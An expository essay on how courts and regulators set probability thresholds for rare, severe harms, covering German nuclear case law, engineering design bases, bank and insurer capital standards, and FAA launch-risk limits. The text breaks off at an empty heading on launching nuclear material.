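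The Wyhl case reached the Federal Administrative Court, which upheld the licence in December 1985, although the plant was never built. The court held that an authority must consider possible harm even when scientists can neither confirm nor rule out a causal link. But it also left the assessment of risk to the executive and held that courts may not substitute their own. A court hearing a challenge to the Biblis reactor still cited that rule in a 2008 letter, which appears in a brief published by IPPNW, a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

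This makes the experts who advise the executive very powerful. Benda acknowledged that their committees largely determine the "state of technology" in practice, although nobody elects them. He wanted parliament to regulate how they are chosen and how they work, and to ensure that minority scientific opinions are heard. He did not want the committees to represent society at large, because that would turn them into a rival parliament. Courts could then check the committees' procedure, which they are better equipped to judge than reactor physics.

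Nuclear facilities have lost their licences after such checks. In 1998 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) confirmed the loss of the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor's licence because of failings in the authority's assessment of earthquake risk. Ten years later, in a case about a store for spent fuel at Brunsbüttel, the same court set aside a ruling against a neighbour who feared a terrorist attack (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008). The regional court then annulled the store's licence, finding that the authority had not adequately examined a deliberate crash by an Airbus A380 or an attack with newer anti-tank weapons (Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht, 2013). A numerical cutoff would have been of little use because nobody has a reliable frequency for such attacks, but the judges could still ask whether the authority had considered the aircraft and weapons that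 now exist.

### The nuclear exit

*Kalkar* allows the state to accept a residual risk but does not oblige it to. After such a risk materialised in Japan with the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany's parliament ordered eight of the country's 17 reactors to close at once and set closing dates for the rest. In June, Chancellor Angela Merkel told parliament she had accepted the residual risk of nuclear power because she was convinced that, by human judgement, it would never materialise in a technologically advanced country.

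The Fukushima accident had not made German reactors physically more dangerous, and the operators argued that parliament had no new evidence against them. In 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the nuclear phase-out. It ruled that parliament could speed up the closures because of Fukushima even without new findings about the danger, but had to compensate the companies for some of their losses. The standard of practical reason is therefore a minimum level of protection, and voters may insist on more. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

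### The collider complaint

In February 2010 the Constitutional Court applied the doctrine to a complaint about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the collider would create tiny black holes that could grow and destroy the Earth, at worst within five years. Most physicists ruled this out, partly because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere. Germany is a member of CERN, and the woman wanted its government to press for a cap on the collider's energy until somebody had empirically refuted her warning. Two administrative courts turned her down, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) refused to hear her complaint.

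The judges repeated that the state must act at a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, rather than simply saying that the probability was too low. They held that harm on an "apocalyptic" scale must be practically excluded. The state has to take precautions if scientists are discussing a comprehensible way in which such harm could occur, or at least cannot completely rule it out. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it has to stop.

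These duties apply only if a complainant first makes a coherent case that a danger exists. She must address the evidence against her theory at a technical level suited to the field. She may not rely on a general distrust of physics, on assumptions that contradict well-tested knowledge, or on a chain of events that nobody can check independently. She also cannot leave it to the state to prove her wrong.

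The complaint failed this test. Its arguments involved an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", ideas which the woman herself said nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The woman could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen, in the English wording of the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

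The scale of the feared disaster did not lower this requirement. The judges reasoned that if it did, authorities could not tell relevant warnings from mere prophecies, and anyone could stop a research project by inventing a catastrophe to fit it. They distinguished *Kalkar* because everyone in that case agreed that the reactor contained deadly radioactive material, and disagreed only about whether engineers could control it. In the CERN case, the dispute was about whether a hazard existed at all.

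One objection to the doctrine is that it gives too little weight to severity. In 1978 the Constitutional Court used the phrase "practically excluded" for a reactor accident, and in 2010 it used the same phrase for the destruction of the Earth. It has never said how quickly the permitted probability should fall as the harm grows. If the permitted probability were inversely proportional to the number of deaths, a limit of 1 in a million for an accident that kills 100 people would imply a limit of 1 in 10 billion for one that kills a million.

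One reply is that severity matters a lot once a complainant has made a coherent case, because the state must then respond even to a possibility that experts cannot exclude. Without such a case, there is no sound basis for estimating a probability. This answers the collider complaint well, but it works less well for a real hazard that scientists barely understand, since the first people to notice it may not be able to explain how it works. Authorities must take unexplained hazards seriously under the *Wyhl* judgment but may dismiss purely hypothetical ones under the collider ruling, and neither decision gives a precise way to tell the two apart.

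## Which extreme events do engineers design for, and what lies beyond them?

The German courts let regulators and their experts decide how strong an earthquake or how large an aircraft a nuclear plant must survive. Engineers answer such questions by choosing a design basis, the set of events that a structure or plant must be built to withstand. For floods and earthquakes, they usually define it with a return period, which is 1 divided by the yearly probability of a larger event. A 100-year flood, for example, has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any given year.

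### What a return period means

The intervals between hundred-year floods vary widely. On the Danube at Passau, they ranged from 37 to 192 years over five centuries, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *100-year flood*. Agencies therefore often give a flood's yearly probability instead of its return period. The US Geological Survey's guide *100 year flood* recommends this as a reminder that one rare flood does not make another less likely soon afterwards.

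If *T* is the return period in years, the chance of at least one larger event in *n* years is

1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*.

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance of getting through all of them. Over 30 years, a common length for an American mortgage, the 100-year flood has a chance of

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 percent.

Many building codes have used the 475-year earthquake, whose chance of occurring over 50 years is 1 − (1 − 1/475)^50, or about 10 percent. Code writers first chose a 10 percent chance over 50 years, roughly the life of a building, and then calculated the 475 years from it.

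The formula assumes that the yearly probability stays the same. If a warmer climate or new paving upstream raises the chance of the old 100-year flood to 2 percent a year, the chance over 30 years rises from 26 to 45 percent.

### Floods and earthquakes in the United States

The US flood insurance programme, which Congress created in 1968, uses the 100-year flood to draw its maps. Officials chose it as a compromise between protecting people and restricting development. *What Are Flood Maps?*, a guide from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines the special hazard area as land with at least a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding. Owners in this area who have a federally backed mortgage generally have to buy flood insurance, while those just outside do not, although their risk may be almost the same.

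If a levee can hold back the 100-year flood with about three feet to spare, the maps can show the land behind it as outside the special hazard area. People may then build more houses there, which increases the damage if a flood overtops the levee. For cities, the Army Corps of Engineers has typically designed levees for a rarer event, the "standard project flood", which it defines by the worst weather and river conditions reasonably characteristic of a region. Adler reports that in practice this is roughly the 500-year flood.

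Earthquake codes have moved further from the simple cutoff. They accept that a severe earthquake may ruin a building and aim mainly to stop it from collapsing on the people inside. American codes long used the 475-year earthquake, which worked reasonably well in coastal California. Shaking with a return period of 2,475 years, or a 2 percent chance in 50 years, is only about one and a half times as strong as the 475-year shaking there, but it can be two to five times as strong in parts of the country where large earthquakes are rarer. A building in Memphis designed for the 475-year earthquake could therefore face shaking far stronger than its engineers had considered.

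In the late 1990s code writers switched to the 2,475-year earthquake for most of the country. They told engineers to design for two-thirds of that shaking, because they judged that a building designed to the code could take about one and a half times its design load before collapsing.

Buildings with the same design earthquake can still have different risks of collapse, depending on how quickly the shaking grows beyond it. In 2010 the American Society of Civil Engineers therefore adopted a target for the collapse itself, of no more than 1 percent in 50 years at most sites, or about 1 in 5,000 a year. To estimate this risk, engineers multiply the chance of each level of shaking by the chance that the building would collapse at that level, then add the results. Here is a simplified example with invented figures:

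| Shaking | Yearly chance | Chance of collapse | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 in 500 | 1 percent | 2 in 100,000 |
| Strong | 1 in 2,500 | 10 percent | 4 in 100,000 |
| Extreme | 1 in 10,000 | 50 percent | 5 in 100,000 |

The total is 11 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.5 percent over 50 years, so this building would pass. Nearly half of its risk comes from the rarest shaking, which a 2,475-year cutoff would have left out. The codes cap the design shaking close to California's major faults, and the risk of collapse there can exceed the target.

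### Dutch dikes before and after 2017

The Netherlands made a similar change to its flood standards after a North Sea storm broke the dikes in 1953 and killed 1,836 people there. A government committee compared the cost of higher dikes with the losses they would prevent, and recommended that the dikes of densely populated central Holland withstand a water level with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. Later standards were 1 in 4,000 for less populated coasts and 1 in 1,250 along much of the big rivers.

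These figures described only the water. A dike can fail in a smaller flood if, for example, seepage washes out the sand underneath it. In New Orleans in 2005, floodwalls along two canals failed before the water reached the top.

Since January 2017 Dutch law has set a limit on the yearly probability of flooding itself for each stretch of dike, from whatever cause. The standards mostly range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000. They rest partly on a limit for individual risk, under which nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood by 2050. Suppose a fifth of the residents would leave before a flood and 1 percent of the rest would drown. The average resident's chance of dying if the dike failed would be 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so the dike could fail with a yearly probability of at most

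(1 / 100,000) ÷ 0.008 = 1 / 800.

The government sets a lower permitted probability where a flood would kill many people at once or cause great economic damage. An ordinary return period does not account for these consequences.

### Which hazards may a nuclear plant leave out?

Designers of nuclear plants consider much rarer events. European regulators generally expect a plant to withstand natural hazards with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. IAEA guidance (2023) describes a two-stage screening for nearby human-caused accidents, such as an aircraft crash or an explosion at a chemical works. Analysts first drop any source too far away to affect the plant. They then estimate how often events from the remaining sources would occur and drop those below a chosen probability. Some countries use a threshold of 1 in 10 million per reactor per year for events with serious radiological consequences.

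Suppose aircraft crash at random over a region at a rate of 1 per 100,000 square kilometres a year, and the vulnerable part of a plant covers 0.01 square kilometres. The yearly chance of a hit is

(1 / 100,000) × 0.01 = 1 / 10,000,000,

which is right at the cutoff. If the analyst divided the traffic into ten types of aircraft, each type would fall to 1 in 100 million and could drop out of the analysis, although the plant would be no safer. The IAEA therefore recommends applying the cutoff to a whole category of events. It also tells analysts to allow for future changes near the site, because air traffic and the chemical industry can change quickly.

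In the United States, analysts have usually left an external hazard out of a plant's risk model if it would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. That is 1 percent of the NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes. For newer reactors, whose estimated risk is much lower, NRC guidance lowers the cutoff proportionally, to about once in 100 million years. In *Screening of Other External Hazards* (2026), Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues at Westinghouse, which sells such reactors, object that a safer reactor then needs more analysis of the same hazard.

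They have a point about the effort, since a rough estimate for meteorites alone exceeds the lower cutoff. But the old cutoff would work badly for these reactors. Westinghouse's AP1000 has an estimated core damage frequency from internal faults of 4 in 10 million a year. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, analysts could leave out a hazard twice as likely to damage the core as all those faults combined.

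International nuclear safety standards require designers to have "practically eliminated" the worst accidents, without setting a numerical threshold. These are sequences of events that would release radioactive material too early for people to take shelter or escape, or in such quantity that protective measures limited in time and area would not suffice. Draft guidance from the IAEA (2022) defines a sequence as practically eliminated if it is either physically impossible or "with a high level of confidence" extremely unlikely. The second condition requires strong evidence as well as a low probability, so an estimate of 1 in 10 million that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand should not meet it.

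The phrase "practically eliminated" resembles the German court's demand that damage be "practically excluded", and it can be criticised as vague for the same reason. The Joint Project (2023), a group of non-governmental organisations, contrasts it with a 2014 statement by European nuclear and radiation regulators that Fukushima had again shown that a severe accident "cannot be completely excluded". The two are compatible, because "practically eliminated" does not mean impossible, but the phrase could easily mislead the public.

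### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this number to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that roughly 10 percent of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That left 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all such faults together.

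Adding up every possible fault to check that total would have been laborious. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

(1 / 1,000,000) × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

The target was therefore based on the accident record of the time and a convenient round number. It also applies to each type of failure separately. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, one type of failure exactly at the limit would cause a disaster every 20 years, but 100 such types would cause five a year. The FAA says that the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

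It credits that record partly to another rule, which has no probability cutoff. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe, apart from a few cases that other regulations cover, such as a bursting engine rotor. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to combinations of failures.

Engineers can multiply the probabilities of separate failures to find the probability of a joint failure only if the failures are independent. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, an analyst who treats them as independent will calculate that both fail together once in 10 billion hours. If pipes from both systems run past the same wheel and a burst tyre would cut them once in 10 million hours, the true rate is about a thousand times higher. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, including fires, bird strikes, maintenance errors and equipment installed too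 close together.

Since 2024 the agency has also set stricter requirements for backups that can fail unnoticed. In one of its examples, an active fault has a probability of 1 in 4 million on a 2.5-hour flight, and the hidden failure of a backup has a probability of 1 in 250. The combined probability is 1 in a billion, but the design still does not comply, because the hidden failure's probability must not exceed 1 in 1,000. This limit stops a manufacturer from using one very reliable part to make up for a backup that is too often broken.

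These rules don't help if the manufacturer misjudges how serious a failure would be. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a bad signal from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed unwanted activation of that software as less than catastrophic, so the ban on single failures did not apply.

### Fukushima

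The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan originally planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that reached a nearby port in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. They had no record of a large tsunami at the site or of strong earthquakes just offshore, which supported their choice, according to the IAEA's report on the accident. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, but Japanese seismologists did not agree that one could happen off their own coast.

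The estimates rose over the following decades. In 2002 the plant's operator, TEPCO, adopted a design height of 5.4 to 6.1 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that assumed no tsunami-generating earthquake along the trench off Fukushima. The same year, a government research body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of that trench. TEPCO tested this possibility in calculations between 2007 and 2009 and found that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake could send water to a height of about 15 metres at the site and flood the main buildings.

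TEPCO asked the engineering society to review the assumptions behind the new figure. While it waited, it took no interim measures against such a wave, and the regulator did not demand any. TEPCO did raise some pump motors after a separate 2009 estimate of 6.1 metres, but it left the emergency diesel generators exposed to flooding.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck, followed by a tsunami that was 14 metres high, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*. The reactors shut down automatically and the generators started, but the water then disabled most of the generators, along with the batteries and the seawater pumps. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

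Experts disagreed about the model behind the 15-metre figure, so the company's caution about it was understandable. The disagreement was a reason to review the sea wall, which would have been expensive to raise, but a much weaker reason to leave the generators unprotected during the review. Japanese courts have differed on how much the managers should have foreseen. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025.

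The tsunami was probably not a very improbable event, although the disaster is sometimes taken as proof that engineers should not ignore such events. Geologists had found sand left by a huge tsunami in 869 on the coast north of the plant, and their evidence suggested that such waves came roughly once in 1,000 years. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 percent chance of being hit by one. A 1-in-10,000 standard, correctly applied, would have covered such a tsunami. The designers had relied mainly on historical records, and they underestimated the hazard.

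### Beyond the design basis

Such underestimates are hard to avoid because the probabilities engineers need are often far smaller than any record can support. If an event has not happened in *n* years of observation, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that its yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. After four centuries without a certain kind of solar storm, they can say only that its probability is below about 1 in 130 a year. To show from observation alone that it is below 1 in a million, they would need three million years of records. The Dutch committee set its 1-in-10,000 water level with less than a century of tide measurements from the Hook of Holland.

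When the record is too short, engineers fit a curve to the data and extend it, or model the physics. The probability they get depends on the model, and it may be smaller than the chance that the model is wrong. Geological evidence can lengthen the record, as the sand from 869 did, but it affects the design only if designers use it.

The tsunami also defeated several safeguards at once. Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, levels of protection that are each supposed to work if the previous one fails. According to the IAEA, the flood struck the first three levels together, and the loss of power and instruments then left operators without the means to carry out the fourth, containing a severe accident. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate systems would have given a misleadingly small number, because it ignores the chance that one wave could reach them all. Earlier floods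 at other plants had given warning. A storm flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant in Madras in 2004.

No one had prepared properly for the water rising higher than expected. Engineers call it a cliff edge when a slightly larger event causes a much worse outcome. A generator in a basement works while the basement is dry, but a little more water can disable it. The design basis had encouraged people to stop asking what would happen if it were exceeded. The IAEA found that people in Japan widely assumed the plants were safe enough, which discouraged staff and organisations from questioning their safety.

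The engineers' main reply is that a structure need not fail when an event exceeds its design basis. The earthquake, for example, shook the reactor buildings considerably harder than the designers had expected, yet investigators found no sign of notable damage to the main safety equipment. This was because the builders had left generous margins. But a margin against one hazard may not protect against another, and they had left no comparable margin against flooding.

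Defence in depth also worked better than the three meltdowns suggest. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived the tsunami and helped the operators keep Units 5 and 6 under control until both reached a safe shutdown on 20 March. Extra generators of the same type in the same basement would not have helped, and the IAEA concluded that the principle remains valid but needs safeguards that are more independent and differ more from each other.

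Regulators have since written more of this into their rules. Japan's new regulator introduced requirements in 2013 to prevent a common cause from disabling every safety function and to limit the damage if a core melts. In draft guidance, the IAEA (2019) asks designers to study external events larger than the design basis to measure the remaining margins and find cliff edges. The NRC ordered American plants in 2012 to keep portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power, and made this a permanent rule in 2019. But a majority of the commissioners voted to drop a proposed requirement that plants protect this equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes that exceeded the original design basis.

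Portable pumps can cool a reactor after a flood, a fire or an event nobody predicted, provided that the pumps survive and workers can reach them. The newer earthquake and dike standards address extreme events differently, by counting the harm from those beyond the old design level.

Engineers still have to set a limit on the events they design for. Fiely and colleagues propose leaving out meteorites more than 1.5 kilometres across, which would threaten a large part of the world's population. Their reason is that damage to a reactor would add almost nothing to the catastrophe and no change to the plant could prevent it, not that such an impact is too improbable to count. That is a sensible reason for a reactor designer to ignore the meteorite, but not for a government to do so. Designers would still have to consider smaller meteorites, because about half of the meteorite risk in the paper's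 calculation comes from objects 25 to 50 metres across, which could destroy a plant while leaving most of the country unharmed.

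## How do banking and insurance rules treat rare losses?

Financial supervisors choose a loss that a bank or insurer should rarely exceed and require the firm to hold enough capital to absorb it, much as engineers choose a rare flood and design a structure to withstand it. Capital is the amount by which a firm's assets exceed its debts. A bank with assets of €105 million and debts of €100 million can lose €5 million before it becomes insolvent.

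### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. For a loss *L* and a confidence level *p*,

VaR(*p*) = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ *p*.

A 99.5 percent value at risk (VaR) over one year is the loss exceeded on average once in 200 years. It does not depend on how far losses could exceed that level.

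Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. Formally, it averages VaR over every level above *p*:

ES(*p*) = 1/(1 − *p*) × ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from *p* to 1.

The Canton of Lucerne's *Risikotragendes Kapital*, an annex to a Swiss cantonal regulation, explains the calculation with 300,000 simulated years. The analyst sorts the years by result and takes the worst 0.5 percent, or 1,500 years. The 99.5 percent expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in those years, while value at risk (VaR) is roughly the smallest loss among them. If the loss in the worst year were ten times larger, ES would rise but VaR would stay the same.

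### The levels in force

| Rule | Measure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Basel, bank loans | 99.9 percent VaR | One year |
| Basel, price changes in trading books | 97.5 percent ES | 10 to 120 days |
| Basel, defaults in trading books | 99.9 percent VaR | One year |
| EU insurers (Solvency II) | 99.5 percent VaR | One year |
| Swiss insurers (Swiss Solvency Test) | 99 percent ES | One year |

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards that countries then enact. Its formula for loans is in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). Suppose a bank lends €1 billion to large companies for a year. In an average year 1 percent of the loans default, and the bank loses 45 percent of the money in each. The expected loss is

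0.01 × 0.45 × €1 billion = €4.5 million.

The bank should cover this from interest and provisions, as an ordinary cost of lending, and hold capital for worse years. The formula assumes that all borrowers depend partly on the state of the economy, which follows a bell curve. It then gives the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Here that rate is about 14 percent, which means a loss of about €63 million. Interest and provisions cover part of that loss, so the bank must hold roughly €59 million of capital for the rest.

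The worst imaginable case is the loss of the whole €1 billion. The Basel Committee considered this highly unlikely and thought holding capital against it would be economically inefficient. It chose the 99.9 percent level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates, so it did not expect banks holding the minimum capital to fail as rarely as once in a thousand years.

For trading books, which hold assets that banks buy and sell on markets, the Committee replaced a 99 percent VaR with a 97.5 percent ES. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the lower percentage does not make the standard weaker. The measures differ when large losses are more common than a bell curve implies. For example, if the chance of losing more than *x* falls as 1/*x*², the new measure is about 26 percent higher.

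The Basel standard for trading books was due to take effect in January 2023, but adoption has been slow. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version to January 2027. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority says it will require banks to get permission for each trading desk that uses an ES model, and in 2025 it proposed delaying this part of the rules to January 2028. American regulators proposed the change in 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025. The EU, Britain and the United States all adopted the older 99.9 percent level for loans years ago.

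Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets the EU's 99.5 percent level for insurers. It covers "all quantifiable risks", but leaves out damage to reputation and the risk of bad strategic decisions. A revised directive came into force in January 2025 and will apply from January 2027 at the earliest, according to PwC's *Unlocking opportunities under Solvency II*. The revision keeps the 99.5 percent level, and Britain also kept it when it replaced Solvency II with its own regime.

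Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, set a 99 percent expected shortfall (ES) standard in its circular *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2016), whose main provisions have since moved into ordinances. If losses follow a bell curve, this equals a loss expected about once in 260 years, so it is slightly stricter than the EU's standard. FINMA's *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018), a fact sheet for the public, calls it protection against a "once-in-a-century negative event". This understates the standard, which averages losses at or above the once-in-a-century level.

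### Two bonds

VaR is flawed because it can be zero even when a large loss is possible. In a standard example, a bond has a 0.4 percent chance of losing 100 in the next year and no other risk. The chance of losing nothing is 99.6 percent, which is above 99.5 percent, so the bond's 99.5 percent VaR is zero.

If two such bonds default independently, the chance that both survive is 0.996² ≈ 99.2 percent, which leaves about a 0.8 percent chance of at least one default. Because 99.2 percent is below 99.5 percent, the VaR of the pair is 100, even though each bond alone has a VaR of zero.

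The measure can therefore discourage diversification. An investor with 100 in one bond reports a VaR of zero. If she splits the money equally between the two bonds, her VaR rises to 50, even though her chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 250 to 1 in 62,500.

ES corrects this. For one bond, the worst 0.5 percent of cases consist of the 0.4 percent in which it defaults and another 0.1 percent in which nothing happens:

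(0.4 × 100 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 80.

(The integral matters here. A simpler definition, the average of all losses greater than VaR, would give 100.) For the two bonds, both default in 0.0016 percent of cases, and a single default fills the rest of the worst 0.5 percent:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.4984 × 100) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 100.3.

The two bonds together have an ES well below 160, the sum of their separate ES figures. The ES of combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate ES figures, so combining positions cannot appear to create risk.

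VaR does even worse if the bonds always default together. The pair then has a 0.4 percent chance of losing 200, but its VaR falls back to zero, so it looks safer than two bonds that default independently. Its ES is 160, which correctly ranks it as riskier.

### Losses just beyond the cutoff

A trader with a VaR limit can exploit this. Suppose she guarantees the bond for a fee of 0.3 a year. The expected payout is 0.4, so the guarantee loses money on average, but it makes a profit in 249 years out of 250 and has a 99.5 percent VaR of zero. She could sell a thousand guarantees on the same bond and the VaR would still be zero, although each would add 80 to ES.

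Shareholders may not object, because their liability is limited. Once the capital is gone, they lose the same amount whether the bank is short by €1 million or €1 billion. Depositors, other creditors and possibly taxpayers bear the losses beyond the cutoff.

ES weakens the incentive but still depends on the estimated probability. If the chance of default in the trader's model is 0.04 percent instead of 0.4 percent, the ES of a guarantee falls from 80 to 8.

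The crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed how wrong such estimates could be. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On a bell curve, the chance of one such day is about 3 in 10^138, so the model was far more likely to be wrong.

UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that it had bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on some of its highest-ranked mortgage securities. Its analysis of past prices suggested that this was enough, so it treated the positions as fully hedged and counted them as zero in its VaR. It lost billions of dollars on such securities. I don't think this was deliberate gaming, since UBS apparently believed its own numbers, but the result was much the same, with a very large loss in a part of the distribution that the limits did not cover.

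### Why nobody can check the tail

A bank can test a daily 99 percent VaR quickly, because losses should exceed it on two or three days in a year of about 250 trading days. Basel's trading rules still use this test, and a bank whose losses exceed its VaR too often must hold more capital.

A 99.9 percent value at risk (VaR) over a year gives a bank only one observation a year, so confirming it with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a loss above the VaR. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* acknowledges that robust direct testing of the default model at this level "will not be possible". It tells banks to rely more on indirect methods such as stress tests, and not to limit these to past events.

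Estimating a 1-in-200 loss would still require about 600 years of records. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, points out that even 200 years of European records would reach back to the end of the Napoleonic Wars, before cars and apartment blocks, and that storms, legal systems and health care have changed since. A longer record would not help much if it covered conditions that no longer apply.

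This is a strong objection to reading the 99.5 percent standard as a measured probability of failure. It is a weaker objection to the capital rule, because a supervisor can use the same model to rank insurers by risk and require more capital from the riskier ones, even if nobody knows the true return period. But the ranking also fails if the model misses the most important risks, as it did with the mortgage securities.

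The Basel Committee requires banks to estimate risk more cautiously when data are poor. They must calibrate expected shortfall to the most severe 12 months in a record that goes back at least to 2007, so a few calm years cannot lower the requirement. In the trading-book default model, they must set every borrower's annual probability of default at 0.03 percent or higher. Where data on a particular price are too sparse to model, the bank must use a stress scenario instead, and if its supervisor finds the scenario unacceptable, it must assume the maximum possible loss. Unlike a de minimis rule, which would treat small probabilities as zero, these provisions round small or poorly understood probabilities up.

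### Stress tests

A stress test starts with an event, such as a deep recession, and estimates what the firm would lose. It doesn't require the event's probability, so it can include events that fall beyond a VaR model's cutoff. Banks ran such tests before the crisis, and supervisors relied on them much more afterward. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a recession deeper than forecasters expected and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

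The Federal Council's *AVO* (2006), the Swiss ordinance on insurance supervision, requires insurers to analyze scenarios set by the regulator, FINMA, and to devise their own, including extreme events that affect several kinds of risk at once. If an insurer's model does not capture a scenario properly, the scenario must count toward the required capital. FINMA can, for example, add it to the model's distribution of losses or impose a surcharge.

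Reverse stress tests start by assuming the firm has failed and work back to what could have caused it. This makes it harder for managers to choose only scenarios they know the firm would survive. Similarly, Swiss insurers' yearly self-assessment must include at least one scenario that could threaten the insurer's existence, according to the IMF's *Technical Note on Insurance Regulation and Supervision* (2025).

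Stress tests still require some judgement about probability, since somebody has to decide which scenarios are worth running and how severe to make them. They can also repeat a model's mistakes, as when UBS counted its supposedly hedged securities as zero in its stress tests too.

### How much failure the standard allows

An insurer that stayed exactly at the EU's minimum would have a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing all its capital. Over a 30-year policy, that adds up to

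1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14 percent.

No regulator in the earlier sections would accept such a figure for a person's death. Financial supervisors can accept it partly because an insolvent insurer usually still has most of the money it owes. They also intervene before an insurer runs out of money. When a Swiss insurer's capital falls below the required level, FINMA can make it reduce its risks or transfer its policies to another company.

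Most firms hold more than the minimum. The 131 companies in FINMA's *SST 2024 Survey* (2024) together had 192.5 billion Swiss francs of capital, about two and a half times the required 75.9 billion. The survey compares losses in scenarios such as a worldwide depression, a pandemic or terrorism with the largest loss an insurer could bear and still meet the requirement.

The cutoff is therefore a solvency standard for a single firm. Supervisors accept that some firms will fail, because enough capital to protect every firm against every loss would cost too much, but they still treat losses beyond the cutoff as important.

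The standard is less informative about a whole banking system. If 1,000 banks each had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of failure, one would fail each year on average. But in Basel's formula, extreme loan losses come from a single factor that affects every borrower, so the failures would tend to cluster, with none in most years and a great many in a few. Since 2016 regulators have required the world's most systemically important banks to hold extra capital, because the failure of one would do so much damage to the others.

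## What probability limits apply to global or irreversible harm from space activities and physics experiments?

Some harms from space activities and physics experiments would be irreversible, such as contaminating another world's ocean with Earth microbes or destroying the Earth. Space agencies and physicists have had to decide what probability of such harms is acceptable. The most detailed limits, however, apply to the more ordinary risk that a rocket will fall on someone.

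### Rockets and falling debris

The FAA's rules for licensing commercial space launches limit the expected number of public casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries, to 1 in 10,000 per launch (section 450.101, eCFR). No member of the public may face a more than 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The same limits apply separately to each re-entry.

The first figure is a population risk, so the allowed probability of an accident depends on how many people it would injure. If a rocket could fail in only one way, the allowed probability of that failure would be 1 in 10,000 if it would injure one person, but only 1 in a million if it would injure 100.

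The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, a professional body, recommended the same two figures in 2014. It wanted the yearly risk to people on the ground to be about a third of the risk from conventional aircraft. But a limit on each launch does not cap the yearly total. If every launch were exactly at the limit, 100 launches a year would cause one casualty a century on average, and 1,000 would cause one every ten years. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that the FAA has dropped a rolling limit on the risk to aircraft even as launches become more frequent.

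A separate rule covers accidents that could hurt many people, and it disregards how unlikely they are. Suppose a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would drop a rocket on a town and injure five people. The expected number of casualties is 0.00005, half the collective limit. But the FAA also limits the casualties expected if the failure does happen to 0.001, and five is far above that. The operator must therefore be able to abort the flight, usually by destroying the rocket, or show that the vehicle has a reliable enough record. The rule still has a cutoff, since it covers only "reasonably foreseeable" failures.

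In November 2026 the FAA proposed an easier way for operators of spacecraft that fall out of orbit uncontrolled to comply, by showing that the vehicle would break into pieces small enough that one event would be unlikely to cause multiple casualties. The agency reasons that the debris would scatter over a very large and probably thinly populated area, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). The proposal was open for comment until 9 December.

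### Launching nuclear material

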